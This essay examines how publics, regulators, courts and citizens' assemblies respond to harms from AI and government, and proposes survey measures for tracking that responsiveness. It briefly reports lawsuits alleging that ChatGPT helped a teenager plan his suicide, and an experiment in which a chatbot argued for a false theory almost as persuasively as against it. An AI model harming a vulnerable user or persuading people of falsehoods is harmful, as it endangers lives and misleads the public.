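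Public opinion can support such checks, but only if people respond to warnings as well as to disasters. Responding to warnings is harder, because people have to accept a definite loss to avoid something that may never happen.

Some decisions are reversible in principle but hard to reverse in practice. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026) gives the example of a hospital that has no safe way to provide a service without its AI system, even though its oversight committee can order the system suspended. The hospital could keep staff who can do the work themselves and test in advance whether it can switch systems, but both cost money and may seem wasteful until something goes wrong.

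An AI system can also make its own mistakes harder to notice. If the welfare agency dismisses the clerks who used to assess claims, fewer people will recognize a wrongful refusal. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) suggests that the gradual loss of society's ability to detect, contest and correct errors may be a more serious danger than any single catastrophic output. It recommends that safety reviews assess whether a system improves or weakens an institution's ability to correct itself. The recommendation is sensible, but the argument is based on reasoning about institutions, not measurements of this decline.

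### False alarms and manipulation

The same formula applies when the accusation is false. If voters can't tell that the reports about the screening program are invented, a responsive public removes an innocent governor with a four-point lead 75% of the time, compared with 25% for a less responsive public.

Ideally, the public responds much more to true accusations than to false ones. Suppose responsiveness is 4 when the accusation is true and 1 when it is false. If the governor has a lead of 4, she loses 50% of the time when she is guilty and 16% when she isn't. The table compares this discerning public with one that has a responsiveness of 6 to all accusations, true or false.

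| Accusations | Removed by the public that responds to everything | Removed by the discerning public |
|---|---|---|
| 100 true, 100 false | 75 guilty, 75 innocent | 50 guilty, 16 innocent |
| 180 true, 20 false | 135 guilty, 15 innocent | 90 guilty, 3 innocent |

The discerning public clearly does better when half of the accusations are false. When only a tenth are false, the public that responds to every accusation removes 45 more guilty officials but also 12 more innocent ones, and many people would accept that trade-off.

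A false alarm about a vaccine did lasting damage in Britain, where parents who ignored the news protected their children better than parents who responded to it. In 1998, the doctor Andrew Wakefield and colleagues published a paper in *The Lancet* that suggested a link between autism and the combined vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella. Newspapers covered the claim for years. The share of two-year-olds in England who had received the vaccine fell from about 92% in the mid-1990s to about 80% in 2003–04, and measles later returned. Large studies found no link, and the journal retracted the paper in 2010.

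Steady opinion also makes manipulation more expensive. If people's views shift only slightly after each message and then drift back, a company that wants to mislead them has to keep paying for new messages. This protection may matter more as AI lowers the cost of persuasion, especially since a chatbot in the experiments described earlier argued almost as effectively for a false theory as against it.

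But if opinion is steady because people are loyal to their party, it protects guilty allies as well as innocent ones. Opinion that changes slowly is more useful when people are waiting for better evidence and will act on it when it comes.

### When better-informed voters get worse results

More information usually helps a person make a decision, but in an election, politicians adjust to what voters know. *Is Voter Competence Good for Voters?* (Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita, 2014) shows that this adjustment can leave voters worse off than if they had been less informed.

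In one of their models, voters want a policy at 0 on a left-right scale. Moderate politicians always choose 0, while extremists prefer a policy at a distance θ from it. An incumbent chooses a policy for her first term, voters decide whether to keep her, and the winner chooses a policy for the second term. Informed voters see the policy itself. Uninformed voters notice only how well off they are, which depends on both policy and luck.

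An extremist who faces informed voters has to imitate a moderate completely if she wants to be re-elected, because any other policy gives her away. Otherwise she may as well do exactly what she wants. She gives up on re-election if:

δ ≤ 1 ÷ (5 − 3p)

where δ is the weight that everyone puts on the second term and p is the chance that any given politician is a moderate. With uninformed voters, each small move toward the center makes re-election a little more likely, so she settles somewhere in between.

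If the extremist imitates a moderate, voters get a good policy now but can't tell that they are re-electing an extremist. If she doesn't, they get a bad policy but know to replace her. The table shows the model's solution for p = 0.5 and θ = 0.8. The voters' loss is the average squared distance between the policy they get and the one they want, with each term weighted by its importance.

| Weight on the second term (δ) | Extremist's policy, informed voters | Extremist's policy, uninformed voters | Loss, informed voters | Loss, uninformed voters |
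|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.288 | 0.250 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.128 | 0.215 |

Information hurts voters when the second term counts for little, because the extremist stops trying to please them, but it helps them a great deal when the term counts for more. Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita find that some irrational voting rules can also leave voters better off, for similar reasons. They argue that researchers can't judge how well a democracy works from facts about voters without also studying how politicians respond. They don't conclude that voters should know less.

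In the field trials of voter information that Dunning and colleagues pooled, voters received the information so late that they could only react to past conduct. So the trials couldn't show whether politicians would behave better if they expected such information before every election.

Strong accountability can also reward the wrong behavior. *Over-Accountability* (Gersen and Stephenson, 2014) describes cases in which even rational citizens reward a bad action because they lack the information to judge it. For example, a governor might gain more support by publicly banning a harmless AI system than by fixing a dangerous one out of public view. More responsive voters would then strengthen the incentive to choose the ban.

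### Sharks and blind punishment

Voters can also respond strongly to events that no politician caused, which Achen and Bartels call blind retrospection. Their most famous example is a series of shark attacks that killed four people in New Jersey in July 1916. They estimate that President Woodrow Wilson lost about 3 percentage points of the vote that November in the four counties that depended on beach tourism.

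The evidence looks much weaker in Fowler and Hall's *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?* (2017). They compared the presidential vote in affected and unaffected counties, using all 97 recorded fatal shark attacks in the United States between 1872 and 2012. On average, an attack reduced the vote share of the president's party by about half a percentage point in the county where it happened, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. In all ten versions of their analysis, the estimated effect was at most one point in either direction.

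They also applied the New Jersey method to nearly 600 combinations of states and elections in which there had been no shark attack, so it should have found no effect. It produced an effect at least as large as the New Jersey one in 32% of cases and a statistically significant effect in 27%. Coastal counties often differ politically from inland ones, so they can swing together for reasons unrelated to sharks.

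In *Statistics as If Politics Mattered*, Achen and Bartels (2018) reply that they never expected shark attacks in general to affect elections. They argue that the 1916 attacks mattered because they emptied the resorts, where vacancy rates reached 75% in high season, and because people explicitly blamed Wilson for failing to solve the problem. Most other attacks had no such consequences. Achen and Bartels also accuse Fowler and Hall of ignoring local history, for example by counting the docks of Hudson County as beaches.

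Achen and Bartels are right that an average over 97 attacks can't show much about one with unusual economic effects. They are less convincing when they reply to the 600 comparisons that coastal counties have well-known political differences, and that these don't prove the sharks had no effect. That is true, but if the method often finds an effect where none exists, its result for 1916 is weak evidence. Their broader case doesn't depend on sharks, because they also found that voters punished governments for droughts and wet spells across the twentieth century. Some of that punishment may be reasonable, since a disaster can reveal how well a government prepares.

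*Irrelevant Events like College Football Games Do Not Likely Influence Elections* challenges another well-known finding, that college football results affect elections, and argues that they probably don't.

To the extent that blind punishment exists, it weakens discipline by adding luck to elections. If σ doubles from 3 to 6 in the top row of the removal table, discipline falls from 0.66 to 0.38, even though voters respond to the error as strongly as before. AI could add this kind of luck if voters punish a governor for layoffs caused by a product released in another country, or credit her with a boom she did nothing to create.

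### Companies have no election to lose

Voters can't remove a chief executive, so electoral discipline reaches a company only through other people, such as legislators and regulators. Suppose, for illustration, that a legislator's fear of losing leads to a new law half the time, and a regulator enforces that law half the time. The 0.66 in the top row of the table then shrinks to about 0.16 by the time it reaches the company, and the 0.16 in the middle row shrinks to about 0.04.

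Customers, investors and employees can put pressure on a company directly. A large advantage over competitors protects a company much as a large lead protects a politician, because angry customers may stay if its product is much better than the alternatives. Skilled employees are harder to replace. In 2018, thousands of Google's workers protested against a contract to help the US military analyze drone footage, and the company decided not to renew it. Google also promised not to build AI for weapons, but no law required that promise, so the company was able to drop it in February 2025.

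### Regulators

Regulators can study a system before its release, so they don't have to wait for the public to notice harm. Maskin and Tirole's *The Politician and the Judge* offers a theory of when such unelected officials make better decisions than politicians. In the model, an official chooses between two actions and knows which is better for the public. Voters know only which action is more likely to be better. The official might not share the public's goals.

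If the popular action is right 60% of the time, so is a referendum. An unelected official with an 80% chance of sharing the public's goals is right 80% of the time. An elected official who badly wants to keep her job may do no better than the referendum, because she chooses the popular action even when she knows it is wrong.

Fast feedback can prevent this. Suppose re-election is worth three times as much to an official as getting her own way on the current decision. The model's conditions imply that she will choose the right action if voters have more than a one-in-three chance of learning before the election whether she did. If the chance is lower, officials may pander to the public or follow their own agendas.

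Maskin and Tirole conclude that unelected officials are most useful when the public knows little about the right choice, information is hard to gather and feedback is slow. Decisions about releasing advanced AI often meet all three conditions. But they also conclude that elected officials should make the most important decisions and have more discretion than unelected ones. On this theory, a regulator might decide whether a model has passed a safety test, while legislators decide how much risk the country should accept.

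The theory assumes that the official knows the right answer or can find it. For AI, much of the relevant information belongs to the company. Experts can also make mistakes with good information. *Rational Incompetence of Voters* (2025) argues that when the available evidence is lopsided, reasonable and informed voters can make poor decisions without anyone misleading them, and that experts can fail for the same reason.

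The history of drug regulation shows what a regulator can achieve and where it gets its power. In September 1960, a company applied to sell the sedative thalidomide in the United States. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), kept asking for better evidence of its safety. While she waited, doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects. It irreversibly harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide but very few in the United States, because Kelsey had held up its approval before the American public had heard of the danger.

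Kelsey could refuse because of a law that Congress passed in 1938, after a poisonous medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937 and caused an outcry. Without that outcry, she might have had no such power. The thalidomide scandal led to another law in 1962, which required companies to prove that their drugs worked. Public reactions to past disasters thus gave the FDA the power to prevent later ones. A regulator can make up for a public that is slow to respond in a particular case, but a public that stops responding will eventually leave regulators with outdated powers and small budgets.

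### Courts and liability

A court can act for one injured person, whatever the majority thinks. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable for harm to a 20-year-old woman who said their platforms had encouraged addictive use when she was a minor. The damages came to more than $6 million, according to Fox Business' *Jury finds Meta, Google liable in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026). TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial. Scientific American describes the case as a bellwether, meaning its outcome could affect many other lawsuits against social media companies.

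The verdict came years after the harm, and the companies said they would appeal. The damages are also tiny for firms of this size, since Meta's 2024 revenue averaged more than $6 million every half hour. Similar verdicts in thousands of other cases would be a much stronger incentive. Trials can also force companies to hand over internal documents, which give voters and legislators more information about how severe the error was.

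Families have brought similar cases over chatbots. The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had helped him plan his suicide (*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, 2026). The parents of 23-year-old Zane Shamblin sued that November. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits against OpenAI in October 2026.

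These cases depend on whether the product caused the harm. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's claims that the chatbot had told Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it. A court has to decide what caused one death, even if the best evidence of harm concerns a whole population. Suppose a product raises deaths among its users from 100 to 110. It has caused ten deaths, but each of the 110 families can show only a 9% chance that theirs was one of them. Civil courts usually require a plaintiff to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm, so on this evidence alone every family would lose.

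Liability is supposed to make companies careful by requiring them to pay for the harm they do. A company that expects to lose one case in twenty can expect to pay for only about a twentieth of the harm, unless courts award extra damages to make up for the cases it escapes. A company also can't pay more than it owns, so one with $1 trillion could cover at most a tenth of a $10 trillion disaster. If the disaster killed the potential plaintiffs, there might be no lawsuit.

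Requiring companies to buy insurance would help, because insurers would charge more for riskier systems. But insurers may refuse to cover the largest risks, as they did in the early years of nuclear power. Congress responded in 1957 by capping the industry's liability. Courts are therefore better suited to harms that are common, visible and limited in size than to rare catastrophes.

### Citizens' assemblies

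A citizens' assembly gathers a randomly chosen group of people to study an issue, question experts and make recommendations. Its members hear evidence that most voters never encounter, and they have time to discuss it with people who disagree. This deals with two problems from earlier sections, that facts spread unevenly and that the effect of a single message fades quickly.

An assembly's influence depends on what happens to its recommendations. In 2017, an Irish assembly of 99 citizens and a chair recommended loosening the constitution's near-total ban on abortion. A parliamentary committee took up the issue, the government called a referendum, and in May 2018 66% of voters chose to remove the ban. In France, President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a climate assembly of 150 citizens "without filter". But after the assembly reported in June 2020, the government rejected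 some of its proposals and weakened others, and many members were openly disappointed.

*Who Can Change Course?* makes the same point about AI. An advisory panel may help an institution understand a problem, but it corrects nothing if its findings never reach the people who control contracts and deployment. To test whether a panel works, researchers would have to trace a specific concern to a named decision-maker and see what that person did about it. The process would still count as working if the decision-maker kept the system for good reasons, as long as those reasons were on record and the decision remained open to change.

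An assembly could advise a legislature on how much risk to accept from advanced AI, or tell a state agency whether people would tolerate automated welfare decisions and with what right of appeal. It is badly suited to emergencies, because members usually meet over several months and a company can release several new models in that time. For emergencies, a government could keep a standing panel that already understood the subject, with a legal right to a public reply within, say, 30 days. Ministers could reject its advice but would have to explain why.

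## Indicators that could track the public's capacity to respond

No survey seems to follow an AI incident from the first news report to the official response, so nobody can say where the public's response is weakest or whether it has weakened. Five measures would cover most of that path: how many people heard of the incident, how accurate their beliefs about it are, how much those beliefs affect their judgments, how far one party's opinion shifts relative to the other's, and how long a company or government takes to respond.

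### Who heard of it, and what they believe

Asking people whether they have heard of AI no longer reveals much. By December 2025, 96% of American adults had, according to the AI Public Opinion Tracker at USC, the University of South Carolina. Pollsters need to ask about a particular incident instead, and some people will then say they have heard of it when they haven't. Adding an invented incident to the list shows roughly how many:

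reach = (share who recognize the real incident − share who recognize the invented one) ÷ (1 − share who recognize the invented one)

If 46% say they have heard of the screening program's wrongful cutoffs and 10% say they have heard of an invented incident, the estimated reach is (46 − 10) ÷ (100 − 10), or 40%. The invented incident has to sound as plausible as the real one, because if it sounds absurd, few people will claim to know it and the estimate will be too high.

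The Annenberg Public Policy Center already asks its panel how much they have heard about AI in general, and it could add a list of specific incidents. Pollsters would have to ask within a week or two of each serious incident, before people forget. They should ask only a random part of a panel, because people would learn about the incident from the question, which could change their later answers.

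To measure accuracy, pollsters could give people several statements about the incident and let them answer "true", "false" or "don't know":

accuracy = (correct answers − wrong answers) ÷ number of statements

Someone who gets six of ten statements right, gets two wrong and doesn't know the other two scores 0.4. Random guesses cancel out on average. Pollsters could measure this at the same time as reach, using facts from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI.

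The choice of facts can bias the result. If every fact tested embarrasses the governor, her supporters may look ignorant even if they would have done well on other questions. What is known can also change, as it did when METR found that the attack on Hugging Face was much bigger than first reported. Pollsters should therefore score answers against what was public on the day of the interview. Asking again after a correction would show whether it reached people.

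### From belief to verdict

The next measure compares two changes in the same group of people:

verdict change per unit of belief change = average change in verdict ÷ average change in belief

Suppose an audit raises people's estimate of the screening program's faults by 20 points on a 100-point scale, and their support for the program falls by 5 points. The ratio of the drop in support to the rise in estimated faults is 0.25. A panel survey could measure this ratio two or three times a year if each wave included a factual question and a verdict question on the same subject. Annenberg's panel asks for verdicts, such as whether the government has done too little to regulate AI, but its AI questions don't test knowledge of facts.

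The ratio is unreliable when beliefs have hardly changed. If the change in belief is 2 points with a margin of error of 4, dividing by it can produce almost any number. Pollsters should publish both changes and calculate the ratio only when the change in belief is clearly larger than its margin of error.

People may also change their verdict first and their beliefs afterward, and the ratio will then include a change that the audit didn't cause. Researchers can avoid this problem by showing the audit to a random half of participants, but they still have to assume that the audit affects support only through the belief in question.

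A ratio that falls over the years, across similar incidents, would be worrying, though a low ratio is not a fault in itself. Averages can miss part of the reaction. *Partisan Dynamics and the Volatility of Presidential Approval* (2009) found that a group's approval of the president became more volatile when events conflicted with its party loyalties. Pollsters should therefore track both the average of each party's answers and how much those answers vary.

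### The ratio of party shifts

In the United States, the simplest measure of whether the parties moved together is:

ratio of party shifts = change among Democrats ÷ change among Republicans

A ratio of 1 means both groups moved equally far, and a negative ratio means they moved in opposite directions. In the Annenberg panel, opposition to a local data center rose by 12 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans between the spring and summer of 2026, so the ratio is 12 ÷ 15, or 0.8.

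That figure is much less precise than it looks. Treating the two waves as separate samples, each with about 650 Democrats and 510 Republicans, gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.4 to 1.7. The true interval is probably narrower because most people answered both times, but the data are still compatible with equal movement and with one party moving much further than the other. Any panel that repeats its questions can calculate the ratio after every wave, but the ratio is informative only when both parties have moved a long way.

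Researchers should decide in advance which party's shift is the numerator. If they always divide the smaller shift by the larger, the ratio can never exceed 1, and random error will make the parties' shifts look less alike than they are. Researchers should also calculate the ratio in log-odds, to account for groups whose support is already near 0 or 100 percent. Using log-odds makes little difference for data centers, where the ratio becomes 0.85, but it would make a large difference for presidential approval.

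Muñoz, Falcó-Gimeno and Hernández warn in *Unexpected Event during Surveys Design* that an incident may also change which party people say they support. Researchers should therefore use the party each panel member named before the incident.

Opposing parties can also move together because both believed something false. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists a case from May 2026, between Annenberg's two waves, in which Facebook pages run from Bangladesh reportedly shared AI-generated images attacking data centers. Nothing suggests that these images caused the rise in opposition. But if they had misled Democrats and Republicans equally, the ratio would have been close to 1, just as if both had learned the truth. A ratio near 1 is therefore a good sign only if people's beliefs also became more accurate. For data centers, checking this means comparing people's beliefs about water use and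 electricity bills with measured figures.

### How long a response takes

The last measure is a count of days:

response time = date of the first official response − date the harm began

It helps to measure the delay between an AI incident and a developer's acknowledgement of its role in two parts, before and after the first public report. In the Hugging Face case, five days passed before the company announced the attack and another five before OpenAI acknowledged its role. The AI Incident Database's *Apps and Summaries* page already includes a chart of the gap between each incident and its first report. Researchers could update both measurements once a year.

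Data on responses are scarce. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined 962 incidents in the database and found only 48 with a recorded response. Even among incidents added since editors began recording responses in 2023, 5.8% had one. An average response time would leave out the companies that never answered, so a better summary is the share of all incidents that received a response within, say, 90 days.

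Indicators that track responses to AI incidents also depend on how a response is defined. The AI Incident Database's *Defining an “AI Incident Response”* covers public statements by those allegedly responsible for developing or deploying the system. A court ruling or an outside regulator's order would not count, but an explanation could count even if nothing changed. After a Knightscope security robot collided with a 16-month-old boy at a California shopping center in 2016, the company published a report and an apology but gave few details about preventing another collision. Researchers should record the date of the first acknowledgment separately from the date of any change in a decision.

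Some harms have no clear starting date. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which it is unclear when the faulty parts of the algorithm came into use or when the harm to families ended. Response times can also change because the mix of victims changes. Richards and colleagues found tentative signs that organizations harmed by AI receive more substantive responses than individual users do. If more of next year's victims are companies, responses may improve without anyone becoming more accountable to the public.

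### A standing survey

Researchers usually start asking about an incident after it happens, when they can no longer learn what people thought beforehand. A standing survey would avoid this:

1. Before any incident, researchers publish their questions, their main analysis and the severity that will trigger a special survey.
2. They recruit a panel and regularly record its members' party, beliefs and verdicts.
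3. They assign each member a random interview date, so that some people answer every week.
4. When an incident occurs, graders who have not seen any polls rate its severity.
5. Researchers compare people interviewed just before the incident with people interviewed just after it, then question both groups again some months later.

Political scientists often use the comparison in the fifth step. Muñoz and colleagues explain that using it means assuming that nothing else changed opinion at the same time and that the date of a person's interview was unrelated to her views.

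Ordinary surveys often break the second assumption because some people are easier to reach than others. In the 2014 round of the European Social Survey, people who took more attempts to contact were interviewed later in 18 of 21 countries. Those interviewed early tended to be older, less educated and out of work or retired. Comparing answers from before and after an incident would then partly compare retired people with busy ones. Assigning interview dates at random reduces this problem, though some people will still answer late.

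The first assumption is harder to satisfy. The 2016 terrorist attack in Nice fell on France's national holiday, so a change in patriotic feeling afterward could have come from either. Politicians and companies also react to an incident within hours, and the survey will measure the effect of their reactions along with that of the incident. Sometimes the timing is deliberate, as when a newspaper holds a story about a scandal until it will do the most damage or a company admits a failure on a busy news day. Comparing only the few days before and after an incident leaves less time for other events to interfere, but it also leaves fewer people to compare and can miss a response that builds slowly.

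These problems produce many false results. *Type I Error Inflation in Unexpected Event During Survey Designs* reports more than 45 million placebo tests, which look for an effect where there should be none, in surveys from 40 countries. Standard methods should have found an effect about 5% of the time but found one more than twice that often, mainly because different kinds of people answered at different times and because opinion was already drifting. Researchers with a standing panel could run the same comparison on hundreds of ordinary dates and treat an incident as important only if its effect stood out from the results on those dates. Bargsted (2025), in *The Longitudinal Unexpected Event during Survey Design*, proposes combining the method with panel data, which would also let researchers compare each person's answers with their earlier ones.

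### Grading incidents

Measuring responsiveness means comparing the public's reaction with the size of the event, and severity grades would supply the missing measure of size. The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) offers a starting point. It has three grades for actual harm (AI incidents, serious incidents and disasters) and two for hazards, which are events that could have led to harm. Three grades of actual harm are probably too few to compare public reactions closely, since two "serious" incidents could differ greatly in size.

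*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) uses a finer scale, with an AI model rating the incidents in the AI Incident Database on ten kinds of harm, including physical injury, financial loss and invasion of privacy. Mylius removed the original reports' commentary before the model rated severity, because that commentary had contributed to mistakes. In spot checks, the model's rating differed from a human's by one or two points for about 20% of incidents. According to MIT, which hosts the results, the model now agrees with experts about as well as two experts agree with each other.

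Mylius does not claim that a loss of privacy and a physical injury with the same score are equally bad. Researchers should therefore compare reactions to incidents of the same kind, such as two wrongful denials of benefits, before trying to combine everything in one number.

Human graders who follow the news will have some idea of how the public reacted, even without seeing polls, so they should grade each incident from a short factual summary within a few days, before most of the reaction. Each year they should also regrade a few old incidents mixed in with the new ones. If the old ones receive lower scores than before, the graders' standards have shifted, and researchers can adjust for it. An AI grader needs the same check whenever its developer updates the model.

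### How many people to interview

Suppose researchers want to detect a shift from 50% to 55% between two separate samples. They accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting the shift if it is real, which statisticians call 80% power. These choices correspond to the values 1.96 and 0.84 of the normal distribution, so the number of people needed in each wave is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,570

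This assumes a simple random sample. Real surveys weight some people's answers more than others' to match the population, which makes the results less precise. The design effect is how many times larger the sample must be to make up for this. Annenberg's was 1.67 in the summer of 2026, which raises the required sample to about 2,620 people.

| What researchers want to detect | People per wave, simple random sample | People per wave, design effect of 1.67 |
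|---|---|---|
| A 10-point shift | 390 | 660 |
| A 5-point shift | 1,570 | 2,620 |
| A 3-point shift | 4,360 | 7,280 |
| A 5-point difference between two parties' shifts | 3,140 in each party | 5,240 in each party |

Three-point shifts may be common, because many people never hear of an incident. The last row of the table shows why ordinary polls measure the ratio of party shifts so imprecisely.

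Interviewing the same people twice can detect a smaller shift in opinion than interviewing two separate samples of similar size. Two separate samples like Annenberg's, with 1,320 respondents each, could reliably detect a shift of about 7 points. A panel of the 1,241 people who answered both waves could detect one of about 5 points, judging by the margins of error on their individual changes. Separate samples would need about 2,600 people each to match that.

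Splitting one wave around an incident leaves far fewer people to compare. In Annenberg's summer wave, 652 people answered between June 16 and 28 and 668 between July 7 and 19. If an incident had fallen in the gap, comparing the two batches would have reliably detected only shifts of about 10 points or more.

### What existing tools cover

In February 2026 Gallup stopped publishing approval ratings for individual politicians, ending the longest record of Americans' approval of their presidents. It said that many others now produce such figures (Axios' *Gallup's presidential approval ratings poll is ending after eight decades* (2026)). According to the American Presidency Project's *Presidential Job Approval* page, Gallup was the only pollster to have asked the same approval question consistently since scientific polling began. Trump's last Gallup approval rating was 36%, in December 2025.

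Pew and others still measure presidential approval, but switching pollsters can make opinion appear to change when it hasn't. Researchers can estimate the usual difference between two pollsters' results from years when both asked about approval, then adjust for it. Gallup still polls on AI and trust in institutions, as Daily Research News Online's *Gallup to Discontinue Presidential Approval Ratings* (2026) reports. Its yearly AI results are useful for tracking long-term trends, but too much happens in a year to trace a change to one incident.

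Surveys outside the United States cover many countries but in little depth. The Pew Research Center says its Global Attitudes Survey runs in 30 or more countries each year, and that interviewing can take more than eight weeks in some of them. A long interviewing period makes an incident more likely to occur partway through, but it also gives opinion more time to change for other reasons.

The Executive Approval Database, which Gómez Cruces describes in *Datasets*, combines polls on national leaders. It has annual, quarterly and monthly versions, and the annual one covers 113 countries. *Public support for Latin American presidents* used the first version of the database to show that approval in 18 countries tended to start high after an election, fall, and recover as the next one approached. Researchers have to allow for this cycle, or they will blame an incident in a leader's second year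 for a fall that would have happened anyway. The database also doesn't cover companies.

Neither of the main incident collections can show how often AI does harm. American airlines must report accidents by law, but *Initial Collection Methodology* explains that the AI Incident Database's entries are incidents that drew enough attention to get press coverage. Atherton, one of the database's editors, added a cluster of cases from Kosovo in mid-2026 because he had gone looking for them. Of the 148 incidents added between May and July, he put only eight in the group for public-sector power, civil rights and automated institutional decisions, where a faulty welfare system would belong. One of the eight was a wrongful arrest in Maryland from June 2021, almost five years earlier.

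The OECD's collection is faster and less selective. *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a system in which AI models sort news stories every day. By September 2026, the monitor held about 17,600 incidents and hazards. But it adds articles to an incident for only four days, and later articles are likely to appear as a separate incident. It would therefore split a scandal that emerged over several years, as the Dutch one did, into many small incidents. The OECD doesn't verify the news reports, and the OpenAI models that sort them may have to classify OpenAI's own failures.

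Both collections depend on journalists' interest, so a rising count may mean more harm or only more coverage. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) found that some kinds of harm received a growing share of coverage, others received a shrinking share, and the rest were covered in bursts. Compulsory reporting would measure harm without depending on the news, but *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that nobody has yet introduced AI incident reporting on a wide scale.

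The largest gaps are in the early steps. Regular surveys cover AI in general, so they can't show who heard of a given incident or whether they understood it. To fill this gap, pollsters could take some questions from the AI SHARE database described by Dreksler and colleagues, which holds about 1,800 questions from 218 studies. None of the five measures covers what people do after changing their minds. Counts of complaints to agencies and comments on proposed rules could help, but organized campaigns can inflate both.

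### What would count as decline

Researchers should say what they would count as decline before they collect the data. The clearest evidence of decline would be that incidents of the same kind and severity change people's judgments less than they used to, even though as many people hear of the incidents and understand them.

| What changes over several years | Likely problem |
|---|---|
| Fewer people hear of serious incidents | News no longer reaches them |
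| As many people hear, but accuracy falls | False reports, or distrust of true ones |
| Beliefs stay accurate, but verdicts change less | Party loyalty, shifting of blame or low expectations |
| Verdicts change as much, but responses take longer | Companies and officials feel less pressure |

If the public's verdicts kept changing as much as before after incidents of similar severity, that would be evidence against a decline in responsiveness, even if the parties remained far apart. Smaller shifts would not prove a decline if opinion was already close to its limit, or if people had learned to ignore false alarms while still reacting to real harm. Researchers could check for the second possibility by including some reports that later proved false.

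A reliable answer will take years because incidents differ so much. Suppose the average serious incident shifts verdicts by 6 points, with a standard deviation of 4 points between incidents. Researchers would need about 28 incidents in each of two periods to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the average to 3 points. At six serious incidents a year, that would take more than nine years. Detecting a fall from 6 points to 4 would require about 63 incidents in each period.

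An annual experiment could give an earlier warning. Each year, researchers would show a random half of a new sample the same description of an AI incident, then compare the two halves' verdicts. Because the description never changes, researchers wouldn't have to judge whether one year's event was as large as another's. With about 3,140 people in each half, or 5,240 with Annenberg's design effect, two years of data would be enough to detect a fall in the effect from 10 points to 5. The experiment can't measure whether news reaches people, since everyone in the chosen half reads the description. The same story may also become less surprising as AI failures grow more common, so researchers would have to ask people beforehand how often they expect such failures.
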